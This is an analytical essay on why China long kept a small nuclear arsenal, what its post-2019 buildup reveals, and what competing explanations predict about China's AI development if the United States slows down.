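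The plan had serious weaknesses. Chinese missiles could be launched only from sites surveyed beforehand, and the warheads were stored elsewhere, so an attack without warning might have caught nearly everything in garrison. Wu lists four ways to make retaliation certain: building a very large arsenal, keeping quiet submarines at sea, launching on warning, or constantly moving missiles. China did none of these. It could at least have put its missiles on alert, which would have cost little, but its leaders put political control first.

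He therefore rejects Fravel and Medeiros's term "assured retaliation" and calls China's standard "uncertain retaliation". He also reads Marshal Nie's famous phrase differently. He translates it as the "rudimentary" means of a counterstrike, and takes it to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible rather than guaranteed.

China's leaders took much longer than its enemies to believe in the force:

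| Period | Main Chinese forces | View in Washington and Moscow | View in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–71 | A few DF-2s; 2 H-6 bombers, later about 30 | China could not retaliate | China could not retaliate |
| Mid-1970s | About 25 DF-3s added | China could retaliate | Zhou warned that the Second Artillery might become an "empty shell" |
| 1977–83 | More DF-3s, first DF-4s and DF-5s | Probably unchanged | Deng still relied on a long people's war to deter an invasion |
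| From 1984 | About 110 DF-3s, 8 DF-4s, 2 DF-5s | Probably unchanged | China could retaliate |

The gap of about ten years arose because foreign analysts could see the missiles but could not tell whether the crews could fire them. Until March 1977, no Second Artillery unit had launched a missile without help from the factories or the test ranges. Even after that, the force could not operate its missiles for half of every year, because the experienced soldiers had gone home and the recruits were still learning. It solved this problem around 1980 and went on combat duty in 1984.

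Some of this evidence is thin. Wu's source for the Soviet view in the 1970s is a Russian colonel who wrote in 1994. His evidence for Beijing's confidence in the 1980s comes partly from articles and speeches meant to tell the world that China could now hit back, which a government would want the world to believe whether or not it was true. But the date fits well with Zhang's claim that China's leaders judged the force of the 1980s sufficient. It also suggests that they had been waiting for crews who could launch the missiles, and that the number of warheads may have been a secondary concern.

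### The United States becomes a rival again

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in 1996 the United States sent aircraft carriers near Taiwan. If China's arsenal followed its main adversary, China should then have begun building a force that could hit the United States.

China's arsenal shifted a little towards longer-range missiles from the mid-1990s. The number of DF-5s rose from 7 in 1994 to about 18 by the end of the decade, and Fravel and Medeiros date China's effort to improve its second strike to the mid-1990s. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review* (2021), the Pentagon counted about 60 Chinese ICBMs in 2011 and 100 in 2020. The total stockpile, on the later estimate, grew by only one warhead between 1995 and 2005. Even in 2019, most of China's warheads were on missiles that couldn't reach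 the continental United States.

The ICBM force grew about eightfold between 1994 and 2011 but by only two-thirds in the following nine years. Much of the shift towards American targets therefore came before 2011, which is a problem for Zhang if he explains the slow growth by dating the new rivalry to after that year. The timing is partly a matter of engineering, since the DF-31 wasn't ready until 2006.

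The other problem is that it's easy to choose the date after seeing when the arsenal grew. Most people would see American carriers off Taiwan and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade as the acts of a main adversary. If they don't count because China didn't respond with more warheads, no evidence from the 1990s could contradict the threat explanation. Fravel and Medeiros criticized the same circularity in Lewis's work.

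The Carnegie Endowment (2021) gives Zhang some independent support, though. It describes Chinese experts as worried for decades about American missile defences and precision weapons, and agreed on the need for gradual modernization. The top leaders apparently had more important priorities and saw no immediate external threat, so they didn't order a massive buildup. The threat explanation can accommodate this, but it then depends heavily on the leaders' judgement. Leaders who saw no urgent nuclear danger in the 1996 crisis must also have thought that a small force gave them considerable security, which is most of what the restraint explanation claims.

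### What would a first strike have left?

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how well China could have retaliated after a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. It was especially poor in 2000, when China had no mobile ICBMs, and even in 2010 China couldn't count on landing a single warhead.

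The model depends heavily on how likely the attacker is to find mobile missiles. It assumes that China would move them to underground sites nearer the front in a crisis, which gives American satellites and aircraft several chances to spot them. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applies the same model to China's much larger recent and future forces:

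- With the silos of 2025, China should expect none of its silo-based missiles to survive. With those planned for 2035, it should expect no more than two or three, out of about 350 new silos.
- Very few of the mobile ICBMs survive if the attack comes in peacetime.
- If the mobile missiles are on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

These results are for later forces, but they give a rough idea of how the earlier ones would have fared. Two or three survivors out of 350 is somewhat under 1 percent. If that survival rate had applied to the 18 or so silos of the late 1990s, the chance of even one missile surviving would have been about one in seven. The real chance was probably higher, because American weapons were less effective against silos then and some of China's silos may have been well hidden. Some American assessments were equally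 bleak, according to a retired Chinese colonel cited in ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*. He didn't identify the assessments, but said they had only one Chinese warhead surviving and reaching the United States.

A one-in-seven chance of losing a city is still a terrible risk, and by Healey's rule it would be more than enough to deter an attack. But it left China almost no margin if its chance of retaliating fell.

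### Missile defence and precision weapons

China's odds of being able to retaliate after a first strike got worse. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. It said they were meant to stop North Korean missiles. The interceptors would be useless against a full Russian attack, but they might stop the two or three missiles China had left after a first strike.

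Accurate conventional weapons threatened the same missiles before launch. They also complicated China's no-first-use pledge. If American cruise missiles destroyed China's launchers without a nuclear explosion, China would have to decide whether the pledge still applied. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) says Chinese modernization aims to ensure that part of the force survives either a nuclear or a conventional attack.

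The effects of precision weapons and missile defences multiply. Suppose China has 20 missiles, each with a 10 percent chance of surviving and reaching a city. If precision weapons then halve the number that survive, and defences stop half of the rest, the expected number reaching a city falls from two to 0.5.

| | Chance that each missile gets through | Chance that at least one of 20 does | Missiles needed to get back to 88% |
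|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack only | 10% | 88% | 20 |
| Precision weapons added | 5% | 64% | About 41 |
| Missile defences added too | 2.5% | 40% | About 83 |

A government that wanted to keep the same chance of retaliation would need four times as many missiles, even though its ideas about deterrence hadn't changed. It could also make each missile harder to find or put several warheads on it, which is mostly what China did. Talmadge concludes in *China and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that China's improvements up to then were largely about survivability and showed no move away from no first use.

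American policy made the Chinese more suspicious. The United States had long resisted admitting that it was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine whether it should keep trying to destroy most of China's nuclear force before launch, to limit the damage China could do. They quote Chinese experts who thought something must be seriously wrong if the United States couldn't say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American missile defences and conventional weapons could push China either to expand its force or to adopt a riskier posture, such as launching on warning. By 2017–22, according to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), many Chinese authors thought the balance that had allowed China a fairly small deterrent was becoming more fragile.

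Even so, the stockpile grew only from 235 warheads in 2005 to 290 in 2019. This is a weak response if China was sizing its force to keep a fixed chance of retaliation, although weapons take a long time to build and better missiles were part of the response. Wu argues that China's standard was very low to begin with, so its leaders could watch the odds of retaliation get worse for years before they felt they had to do much about it. He adds that missile defence makes both sides less certain, since neither can know how many missiles would get past it.

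### The superpowers cut and China stays put

The American and Soviet arsenals shrank enormously after the mid-1980s. These totals use the stockpile figures from the start, with the later estimate for China:

| | 1985 | 1995 | 2005 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union/Russia | 61,950 | 29,083 | 15,360 | 8,135 |
| China | 222 | 234 | 235 | 290 |
| Superpower warheads for each Chinese one | 279 | 124 | 65 | 28 |

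American cuts shrank the gap between the two stockpiles from about 23,000 warheads in 1985 to about 3,500 in 2019. China didn't cut its own force in return, and it didn't use the opportunity to catch up. It still had far too little bomb material to match the American stockpile, but it had enough for several hundred more warheads.

It also isn't clear that China's arsenal had grown along with the Soviet Union's. The Soviet stockpile doubled between 1975 and 1985, but estimates differ on whether China's did too.

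The restraint explanation easily accounts for the size of China's arsenal while its adversaries were cutting theirs, because it doesn't tie that size to any other country's arsenal. The constraint explanation fits this period poorly, because China's arsenal did not grow for twenty years even though the country had spare fissile material in storage.

The cuts in its adversaries' arsenals don't count against the threat explanation, because they hardly affected whether China's force would survive an attack. If that force presented 100 targets, counting silos, tunnels, garrisons and bases, and an attacker wanted to put three warheads on each, the attack would take 300 warheads. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so it could have kept half of them back for Russia and still had more than twice as many as it needed. A Chinese planner worried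 about a first strike had no reason to feel safer in 2019 than in 1985, and some reason to feel less safe.

China's failure to cut its arsenal is evidence against the simpler idea that it was reacting to the size of other countries' arsenals. But it doesn't show whether China's leaders were responding to the threat they faced or keeping to a fixed idea of how many weapons were enough.

### The offer of 1982

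China had once said that it would respond to cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals. In June 1982 its foreign minister, Huang Hua, told a special session of the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and halve their arsenals. He said that the other nuclear powers, including China, would then stop too and reduce their own arsenals.

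By 1995 the American and Russian stockpiles were both 53 percent smaller than in 1985, and both countries had stopped testing. China was still testing and had not joined the cuts. Its diplomats now asked for "drastic" cuts rather than cuts of one half. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that China would be happy to join talks if the United States came down to China's level. That would have required the United States to cut its 2019 stockpile by about 92 percent.

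China could fairly say that the conditions of its 1982 offer had never been fully met, because both superpowers went on improving their weapons. But the offer may well have been easy to make because nobody expected them to accept it.

China's refusal to cut is easier to defend than its changing of the terms. If China had halved its force in 1995, it would have had under 120 warheads and perhaps four or five ICBMs in silos, at a time when it already had little chance of retaliating against the United States. Leaders who thought they had just enough would have refused, and so would leaders who were watching American capabilities. Neither would have had much reason to make the offer, except to put pressure on the superpowers.

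## What does the buildup since 2019 reveal about the earlier decades?

China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, when it had about 290 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has roughly 600, with more in production. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figure of 620. In the fourteen years before 2019, the stockpile had grown by less than a quarter.

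Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that the Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it thinks production slowed in 2024. To get there from 620, China would have to add about 95 a year, twice its average since 2019. The Pentagon's 2022 report projected about 1,500 by 2035, but the Pentagon hasn't repeated that figure since. Schneider quotes a prediction that China may reach parity with the United States in four or five years. This is hard to believe if parity means matching the whole American stockpile of about 3,700, because China would need to build over 600 warheads a year.

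Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs in three desert fields. For decades before that, it had about twenty ICBM silos. The Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new ones, but Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists couldn't confirm this from satellite images. The silos are therefore better evidence of China's plans than of its current arsenal.

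China says that nothing fundamental has changed. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, quoted by Zhang, promises to keep nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and never to join an arms race. It gives no number, so this wording could describe an arsenal of almost any size. China's assurances are also harder to trust because its state media dismissed the silos as windmills when foreign researchers found them in 2021, according to Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024).

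On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contains no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, though one omission may not mean a change of policy. Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he remembered correctly, China was asking for a cut of just over half, compared with the cut of about 92 percent it asked for in 2020. But the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits than the United States and Russia, because each of them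 has more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones.

### Four readings of the buildup

Scholars and officials explain the buildup in at least four ways, and each explanation implies something different about the decades before it.

| Reading | What it implies about the years before 2019 | Timing in its favour | Timing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits disappeared | China would have built more if it could | Growth came after China had become rich and had solid-fuelled ICBMs | China had money, warhead designs and spare bomb material long before 2019 |
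| The adversary changed | Leaders wanted to be able to strike back, and a small force was enough against Moscow | Growth came after relations with Washington got worse | American missile defence was an old worry |
| A new leader had new beliefs | Earlier leaders' own views kept the force small | Xi took over in 2012 and upgraded the missile force in 2015 | Relations with Washington got worse in the same years |
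| China was biding its time | The small force was a temporary expedient | Growth came once China was strong | Almost any late date would fit |

### Did a limit disappear?

In *The Bomb is Back*, Tong Zhao argued that Mao settled for a small arsenal because he couldn't close the gap with the superpowers, and that China's attachment to restraint weakened as it grew rich. The buildup did come after China became rich, but well after. China could have paid for many more warheads by the mid-1990s, its modern warhead designs were ready in 1996, and its first solid-fuelled ICBM entered service in 2006.

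Bomb material doesn't explain the timing of the buildup either, because China evidently started it with material it had owned for thirty years. By Zhang's estimates, the old stocks are enough for today's 620 warheads, though with little uranium to spare. China's total enrichment capacity stayed flat from 2019 to 2022, then jumped by nearly 40 percent in 2024. By the end of that year, the Pentagon already put the arsenal in the low 600s.

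China will need more fissile material to continue its buildup. Zhang calculates that 1,000 warheads would take about 6 tonnes of new highly enriched uranium. He thinks the most likely source is the enrichment plant at Emeishan, which is outside civilian oversight and isn't needed for reactor fuel. If the whole plant had made weapon-grade uranium, it could have produced about 120 tonnes by 2025. Zhang admits that the evidence is circumstantial, since China's enrichment plants also serve a fast-growing nuclear power industry.

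The old plutonium is enough for about 830 warheads at roughly 3.5 kg each, so reaching 1,000 would take about 0.6 tonnes more. China could get this from its two new CFR-600 breeder reactors. A blanket of uranium surrounds a breeder's core, and neutrons escaping from the core turn some of this uranium into plutonium. If operators remove the blanket early, the plutonium is very good for weapons. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues estimate in *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* that each reactor could make 130 to 165 kg of it a year, enough for about 37 to 47 warheads. At that rate, one reactor could supply the 0.6 tonnes in about four years.

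It isn't clear how soon this could start. Zhang (2026) reports in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* that the first reactor began operating in 2023, but in December 2025 the Pentagon thought it was probably still in testing. China expected to start the second in 2026. China says the reactors are civilian. Russia supplies fuel for the first one, and its agreement with China restricts that reactor to peaceful use, but Albright and colleagues doubt that Russia would enforce this.

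China's new reprocessing plant can separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year from the fuel of ordinary power reactors. That is a large amount compared with the military stock of about 3 tonnes, but the plutonium is of a lower grade. Albright and colleagues think China is unlikely to use it in weapons because it would affect their design and reliability.

Zhao's argument about the gap with the superpowers has another problem. A thousand warheads would still be little more than a quarter of the American stockpile, and Zhao finds no evidence in Chinese leaders' statements that they are now aiming for parity. If they once thought a larger force was pointless unless it could match the superpowers, they must have changed their minds.

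### Did the adversary change while the standard stayed the same?

Zhang argues that China's leaders still wanted a reliable ability to strike back, but against the United States instead of the Soviet Union. He dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 and says the main motive was fear that American weapons and missile defences could defeat China's small force. The choice of weapons fits his explanation well. Most of China's earlier force couldn't reach the continental United States, and China is now adding hundreds of launchers for missiles that can reach much of it.

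Zhao argues in a 2024 report that new American weapons were probably not the main cause of the buildup. China didn't expand its arsenal much after Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence program in 1983 or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. American improvements since then were gradual, while China started building three silo fields at almost the same time. The 1983 example does little to weaken Zhang's argument, since the United States was close to being an ally of China then, but the 2002 example is a stronger objection.

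Zhao also thinks silos are a poor answer to missile defence. China could have spent the money on missiles that manoeuvre around the interceptors, as Russia did. But he concedes that silos may help against a surprise attack. If an attacker needs two warheads for each silo, it needs 40 for 20 silos and 640 for 320. 640 warheads is about two-fifths of the deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States before the treaty expired in February 2026. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, an average of about three of the 320 silos would survive, compared with 0.2 of the 20.

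Silos make more sense if China intends to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. According to the Pentagon, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. For decades, China relied on a force that would have had to absorb an attack before retaliating and might not have survived it. If China now wants to launch on warning, its leaders probably require much more certainty that they could retaliate than they used to, though the adversary may also have changed.

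Ford (2024), in *Thinking About China's Nuclear Weapons Policy*, objects that China faces a smaller foreign military threat, relative to its own strength, than at any time since the eighteenth century. He also points out that the American arsenal has been shrinking for a generation. His point about conventional forces is good, but the size of the American stockpile is a bad measure of the nuclear threat. Even after the cuts, the United States had far more warheads than it needed to attack a force as small as China's.

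Zhao also cites Beijing's silence, arguing that if American weapons had caused the buildup, China would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. China's usual secrecy about its nuclear forces weakens this argument, since it has never even published the size of its stockpile.

### Did Xi have new beliefs about power?

According to Zhao, Xi thinks that a bigger arsenal will change how Americans see the balance of power and make them more careful about pressuring China. On this view the number of warheads matters because other governments notice it, even if China could retaliate with fewer. Zhao traces the policy through Xi's instructions to the armed forces:

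| Date | What Xi told the armed forces or the Party |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | The Second Artillery should become a "powerful" missile force, a word earlier leaders rarely used for it |
| December 2015 | The Second Artillery becomes the Rocket Force, a full military service, and should strengthen its ability to counterbalance rivals |
| 2016 | The Rocket Force should speed up its development |
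| 2018 | China's nuclear forces at sea need to "massively develop" |
| March 2021 | China should "accelerate" its work on a high-level strategic deterrent |
| October 2022 | China should develop a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" |

The timing fits this reading better than the others. Xi began asking for a stronger missile force within weeks of taking over, and missiles and silos take years to build, so one would expect visible growth around the end of the decade. He also praised Russia for putting nuclear weapons first even while its economy declined, which is almost the opposite of what Deng did.

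But Xi's predecessors also believed that nuclear weapons bring status. Deng said in 1988 that China wouldn't count as an influential major power without its bombs and satellites. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao wanted a missile force that suited a great power. All three kept the force small, so a desire for status can explain the buildup only if Xi thought status required many more weapons.

Xi's beliefs are also hard to separate from his fears. In 2020 China's Ministry of State Security reportedly warned that the country faced its worst international environment since 1989 and had to prepare for armed confrontation with the United States. Xi added the word "accelerate" the following March. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* quotes the Pentagon as attributing the buildup to Beijing's long-term view of growing competition with the United States. That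 explanation fits Zhang's account about as well as Zhao's. Zhao himself describes insecurity and ambition as two sides of the same mindset.

Zhao writes that Xi overturned limits that previous leaders had put on the military's nuclear plans. If he is right that the change of leader mattered so much, those leaders must have been holding the arsenal down, at least partly. That would support the restraint explanation for the earlier decades.

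### Had China been biding its time?

Ford thinks it "quite possible" that China's minimum deterrence was always temporary, or even a smokescreen. Under Deng, China needed foreign technology and export markets. It had already lost Soviet help, partly because Mao talked carelessly about nuclear war, and a large nuclear buildup might have frightened the West into cutting China off too. It would have been sensible to build up the economy first and postpone the nuclear buildup until China could cope with the reaction.

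Some of China's earlier decisions left room for a later buildup. It finished modern warhead designs before it stopped testing in 1996, and it is now using its designs from the 1990s. It also kept the option of returning to the neutron bomb. But these decisions don't show that China had already decided to expand its arsenal.

China's plutonium production is harder to reconcile with a secret plan for a large arsenal. China abandoned a third plutonium reactor well into its construction and shut down the other two, and it now has to worry about having enough material for a thousand warheads. A government planning a large force could have quietly kept making plutonium in the 1980s, when few in the West would have objected. Albright and colleagues suspect that China kept the old reactor at Guangyuan capable of restarting. This would support Ford's argument, but they call their conclusion highly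 uncertain.

Such a plan would also have had to pass from Deng to Jiang, Hu and Xi without most of China's nuclear experts noticing. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) thinks that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship with the United States, more than deliberate design does. Ford's reading is also very hard to test, because one could just as easily say that China had been waiting for the right moment if the buildup had started in 2005 or 2035.

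### Why did the 2015 forecast fail?

Cunningham and Fravel predicted in 2015 that China would keep its strategy of assured retaliation and add some missiles and warheads that could reach the United States. They estimated that China could hit the United States with about 83 warheads at the time. A short version of their article, the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, says that China was "unlikely to dramatically increase" its force. This looked right for four years, as the stockpile grew from 260 to 290 warheads, but the stockpile then doubled.

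The forecast rested on several premises:

- Chinese leaders' attitudes to nuclear weapons had stayed fairly constant from Mao to Xi.
- China saw an arms race as a bigger danger than nuclear escalation in a crisis. It could protect a small force by leaving unclear whether no first use would still apply after a conventional attack on its nuclear weapons.
- The stakes in any crisis with the United States would be too low for either side to risk nuclear war.
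- The strategists whose work they read, and the experts they interviewed, were a good guide to what China would do.

The last premise seems to have failed most clearly. Cunningham and Fravel used more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal and interviewed military and civilian experts, but they note that they couldn't interview any planners or operators from the Second Artillery. They probably described the experts' opinions accurately, but the experts weren't making the decision. According to Zhao, shortly before foreigners discovered the silos, even senior military experts were arguing that China's deterrent was still largely credible. Many Chinese nuclear experts learned about the buildup from foreign researchers. If Zhang has the date right, Xi and his generals were deciding the size of the new force at about the time Cunningham and Fravel's article came out.

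The premise about leaders' attitudes also proved partly wrong. Xi kept the no-first-use pledge and the idea that a smaller arsenal can deter a larger one, but according to Zhao he gave nuclear weapons a bigger political role. The assumption of low stakes also looks doubtful after the 2020 warning about armed confrontation. Cunningham and Fravel had already assumed that the United States would keep improving its missile defences and conventional missiles, so unexpected improvements in American weapons don't explain why the forecast failed.

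Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Cunningham and Fravel quote, did better on the size of the force. They predicted in 2006 that American capabilities would push Russia and China towards larger nuclear forces. But this wasn't a great forecast either, because China's large buildup didn't start for about another thirteen years.

The failure matters for the earlier decades because part of the case for restraint relies on the same kind of evidence. Military textbooks and expert articles from the 1990s and 2000s may show what Chinese specialists believed without showing why Jiang and Hu kept the arsenal small. This problem weakens the case less for Mao and Deng, because the evidence there relies more on their own statements.

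### Can a buildup show that the restraint was insincere?

We cannot infer what Deng believed from the silos built under Xi. A government's policy can change because its leaders change, and the earlier leaders may have been sincere. Deng's 1981 remark about having more weapons if others had more suggests that their restraint was also conditional. A leader who sincerely wanted a small force that could strike back might build a larger one if he came to think the small one would not survive an attack.

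The buildup is still some evidence that China's earlier restraint was a pretence, and a hypothetical example shows how much. Suppose that in 2018 someone saw a 20 percent chance of pretence. Suppose also that the chance of a large buildup by now was 90 percent if the restraint was a pretence and 50 percent if it was sincere, since a new leader or a greater threat could have ended sincere restraint. After seeing the buildup, this person should raise the chance of pretence to 31 percent. If sincere restraint had carried only a 10 percent chance of a buildup, the figure would be 69 percent.

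The decisions China made at the time are better evidence of whether its restraint was a pretence than anything it has done since 2019. Closing the reactors counts against a pretence, because it made a later buildup slower and more expensive. A Chinese plan from the 1980s or 1990s to build a much larger force later would be strong evidence that the restraint was a pretence, but Ford doesn't cite one.

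## What does each explanation predict if the United States slows AI?

People who oppose deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI in the United States often argue that China would keep going and take the lead. China's nuclear history looks like evidence on this because China was once far behind in another dangerous technology and for decades made little effort to catch up. If its leaders chose to keep their arsenal small, they might show similar restraint with AI. If they kept it small only because they lacked the means to expand it, an American slowdown might give them a chance to take the lead.

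Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in print, though. Writers on AI mostly draw on other parts of nuclear history. The user DMMF asked in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, why so many people assume that China would keep working on AGI if Western organisations stopped. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most intellectual work as well as people.) DMMF acknowledged that several countries with unimpressive research records had built nuclear weapons on their own. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and predicts that rivals will copy advanced AI too. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, predict that China would cheat on any agreement, citing German violations of the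 Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control treaties.

None of them argues from China's small arsenal, so the predictions below are inferences from the nuclear record. The scholars who study that record haven't endorsed them.

### From warheads to AI

If the restraint explanation holds for AI, China's leaders want the technology for certain purposes, such as more productive factories and a modern army, and think some level of capability is enough. China would then develop AI until it reached that level and stop, whatever the United States did. But if that level were higher than the one at which the United States paused, China would take the lead without having meant to race.

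Under the constraint explanation, China's AI advances as fast as its chips, electricity, money and engineers allow. An American slowdown wouldn't directly tighten any of these limits, so China would continue and use the slowdown to catch up. China might even speed up. If American companies bought fewer chips, chipmakers would have a strong reason to lobby to sell more to China.

Under the threat explanation, more conditions have to hold before China slows down too. Chinese leaders have to fear something that American AI could do, such as finding their missiles or crippling their networks. The slowdown has to make this less likely, and they have to be able to see the slowdown and trust it to last. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging, since China did not reduce its force when the superpowers cut theirs, and the weapons the superpowers kept could still have destroyed China. If the United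 States paused but kept its lead and put its existing AI into weapons, it might look about as dangerous as before.

| | The US slows and China can check | The US says it is slowing and China can't check | The US slows and also sells China better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint explanation | China stops at its own level | No difference | China may reach its level sooner |
| Constraint explanation | China keeps going and closes the gap | No difference | China speeds up |
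| Threat explanation | China slows if it thinks the danger has fallen | China keeps going, or speeds up if it suspects a trick | China may slow more readily, because the US looks less hostile |

The last column would be the best test, because the constraint and threat explanations make opposite predictions there. But American policy on chips is moving the other way.

### Is there such a thing as enough AI?

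Once a country has enough missiles to retaliate, more add almost nothing. It's hard to find a similar point for AI. Oscar Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that no single threshold would give supremacy to whichever country crossed it a week earlier, and that the size of the gap is what counts. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds people at everything important.) A country that cares about the gap can't decide how much AI is enough without looking at its rival. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an even worse case, in which both sides believe the winner takes everything. Each side then races even if catastrophe is likely, because both share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. A contributor to the online discussion *China won't win the AI race* adds that a steady economic and military advantage would be a reason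 to race even without a decisive prize.

These are good arguments, but no number of nuclear weapons was obviously enough for every country either. The superpowers kept building because they also wanted to be able to destroy each other's forces. How many weapons Chinese leaders considered enough depended partly on what they thought the weapons were for. They could also think about AI differently from Americans.

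A bigger problem for the restraint prediction is that AI earns money. Deng could hold down the arsenal by not ordering more missiles, and his factories had few other customers for them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese AI companies against three American leaders. A Chinese leader who thought the country had enough AI would have to tell all of them to stop improving their products. The Party can give such orders, but restraint in AI would be expensive, whereas restraint in warheads was often the cheapest option.

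Being behind is also a bigger disadvantage in AI. Twenty missiles that might survive an attack can deter a country with thousands, but an inferior AI model doesn't cancel out a better one. Its maker may lose customers, and an army that uses it may lose battles. It is less clear how much a lag of a few months matters. The scholar Jeffrey Ding, cited in an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, has noted that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb them often matters more than its ability to invent them.

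China's nuclear weapons also give it some protection if it falls behind in AI. Delaney thinks even superintelligent AI would struggle to disable every warhead in a rival's arsenal, which could leave dozens for retaliation. This protection would weaken if AI became very good at finding mobile missiles and submarines, though AI would also help with hiding and decoys, according to the Modern War Institute's article. If Chinese leaders worried that AI could find their weapons, they might respond to American AI by building more warheads as well as more AI.

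### What could China see?

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't count warheads in a depot. Similarly, outsiders can find AI data centres because they are large and use a lot of power, but what is inside them is harder to see. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the computing capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia.

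The images don't show what the computers are doing. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, with no change an inspector could see. (They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this passage.) They conclude that count-and-cap arms control can't work for AI. This seems too strong, because countries might be able to verify a limit on very large data centres even if they can't verify limits on how people use them.

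AI breakthroughs are harder to detect than nuclear ones. After the first Soviet test, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute's article, similar evidence is unlikely to reveal the first superintelligence.

Poor visibility hardly matters to the restraint and constraint predictions, but it could easily make the threat prediction fail. American companies could stop releasing new models but keep training better ones in private, which might look like a slowdown from Beijing. Delaney thinks verification would be crucial to making a joint slowdown last, because without it each side is under pressure to break out first.

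### Chips in place of plutonium

The closest thing AI has to fissile material is computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the ban by renting chips in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that foreign data centres with customers in China now have to identify the end users.

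China's own chips are a poor substitute so far. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, the American market leader. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because export controls restrict the most important ways for it to grow. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Inner Mongolian site, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so power isn't the problem.

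These numbers support the constraint explanation for AI much more clearly than the plutonium numbers did for warheads. China had bomb material to spare and shut down its own reactors, whereas a rival is now withholding chips and China is spending heavily to replace them. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that a Chinese ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. The report comes from a minor news site, so the figures need some caution. If they are right, China plans to spend about $106 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend about six times as much in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

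Compute is also a much less stable limit than plutonium. China's plutonium stock stayed roughly the same for thirty years, while Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Even if Huawei's output grew that fast, which export controls probably prevent, it would take about two years and eight months to grow 25-fold and reach Nvidia's current output. A six-month American pause would not come close to removing China's disadvantage in chips.

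China is allowed to buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under licence, but it has ordered very few. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chip industry. This fits badly with the idea that China is going as fast as it can, because a government that wanted the best possible AI immediately would presumably take every chip it could get. Beijing seems willing to go more slowly now to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off, as the Soviet Union did in 1960.

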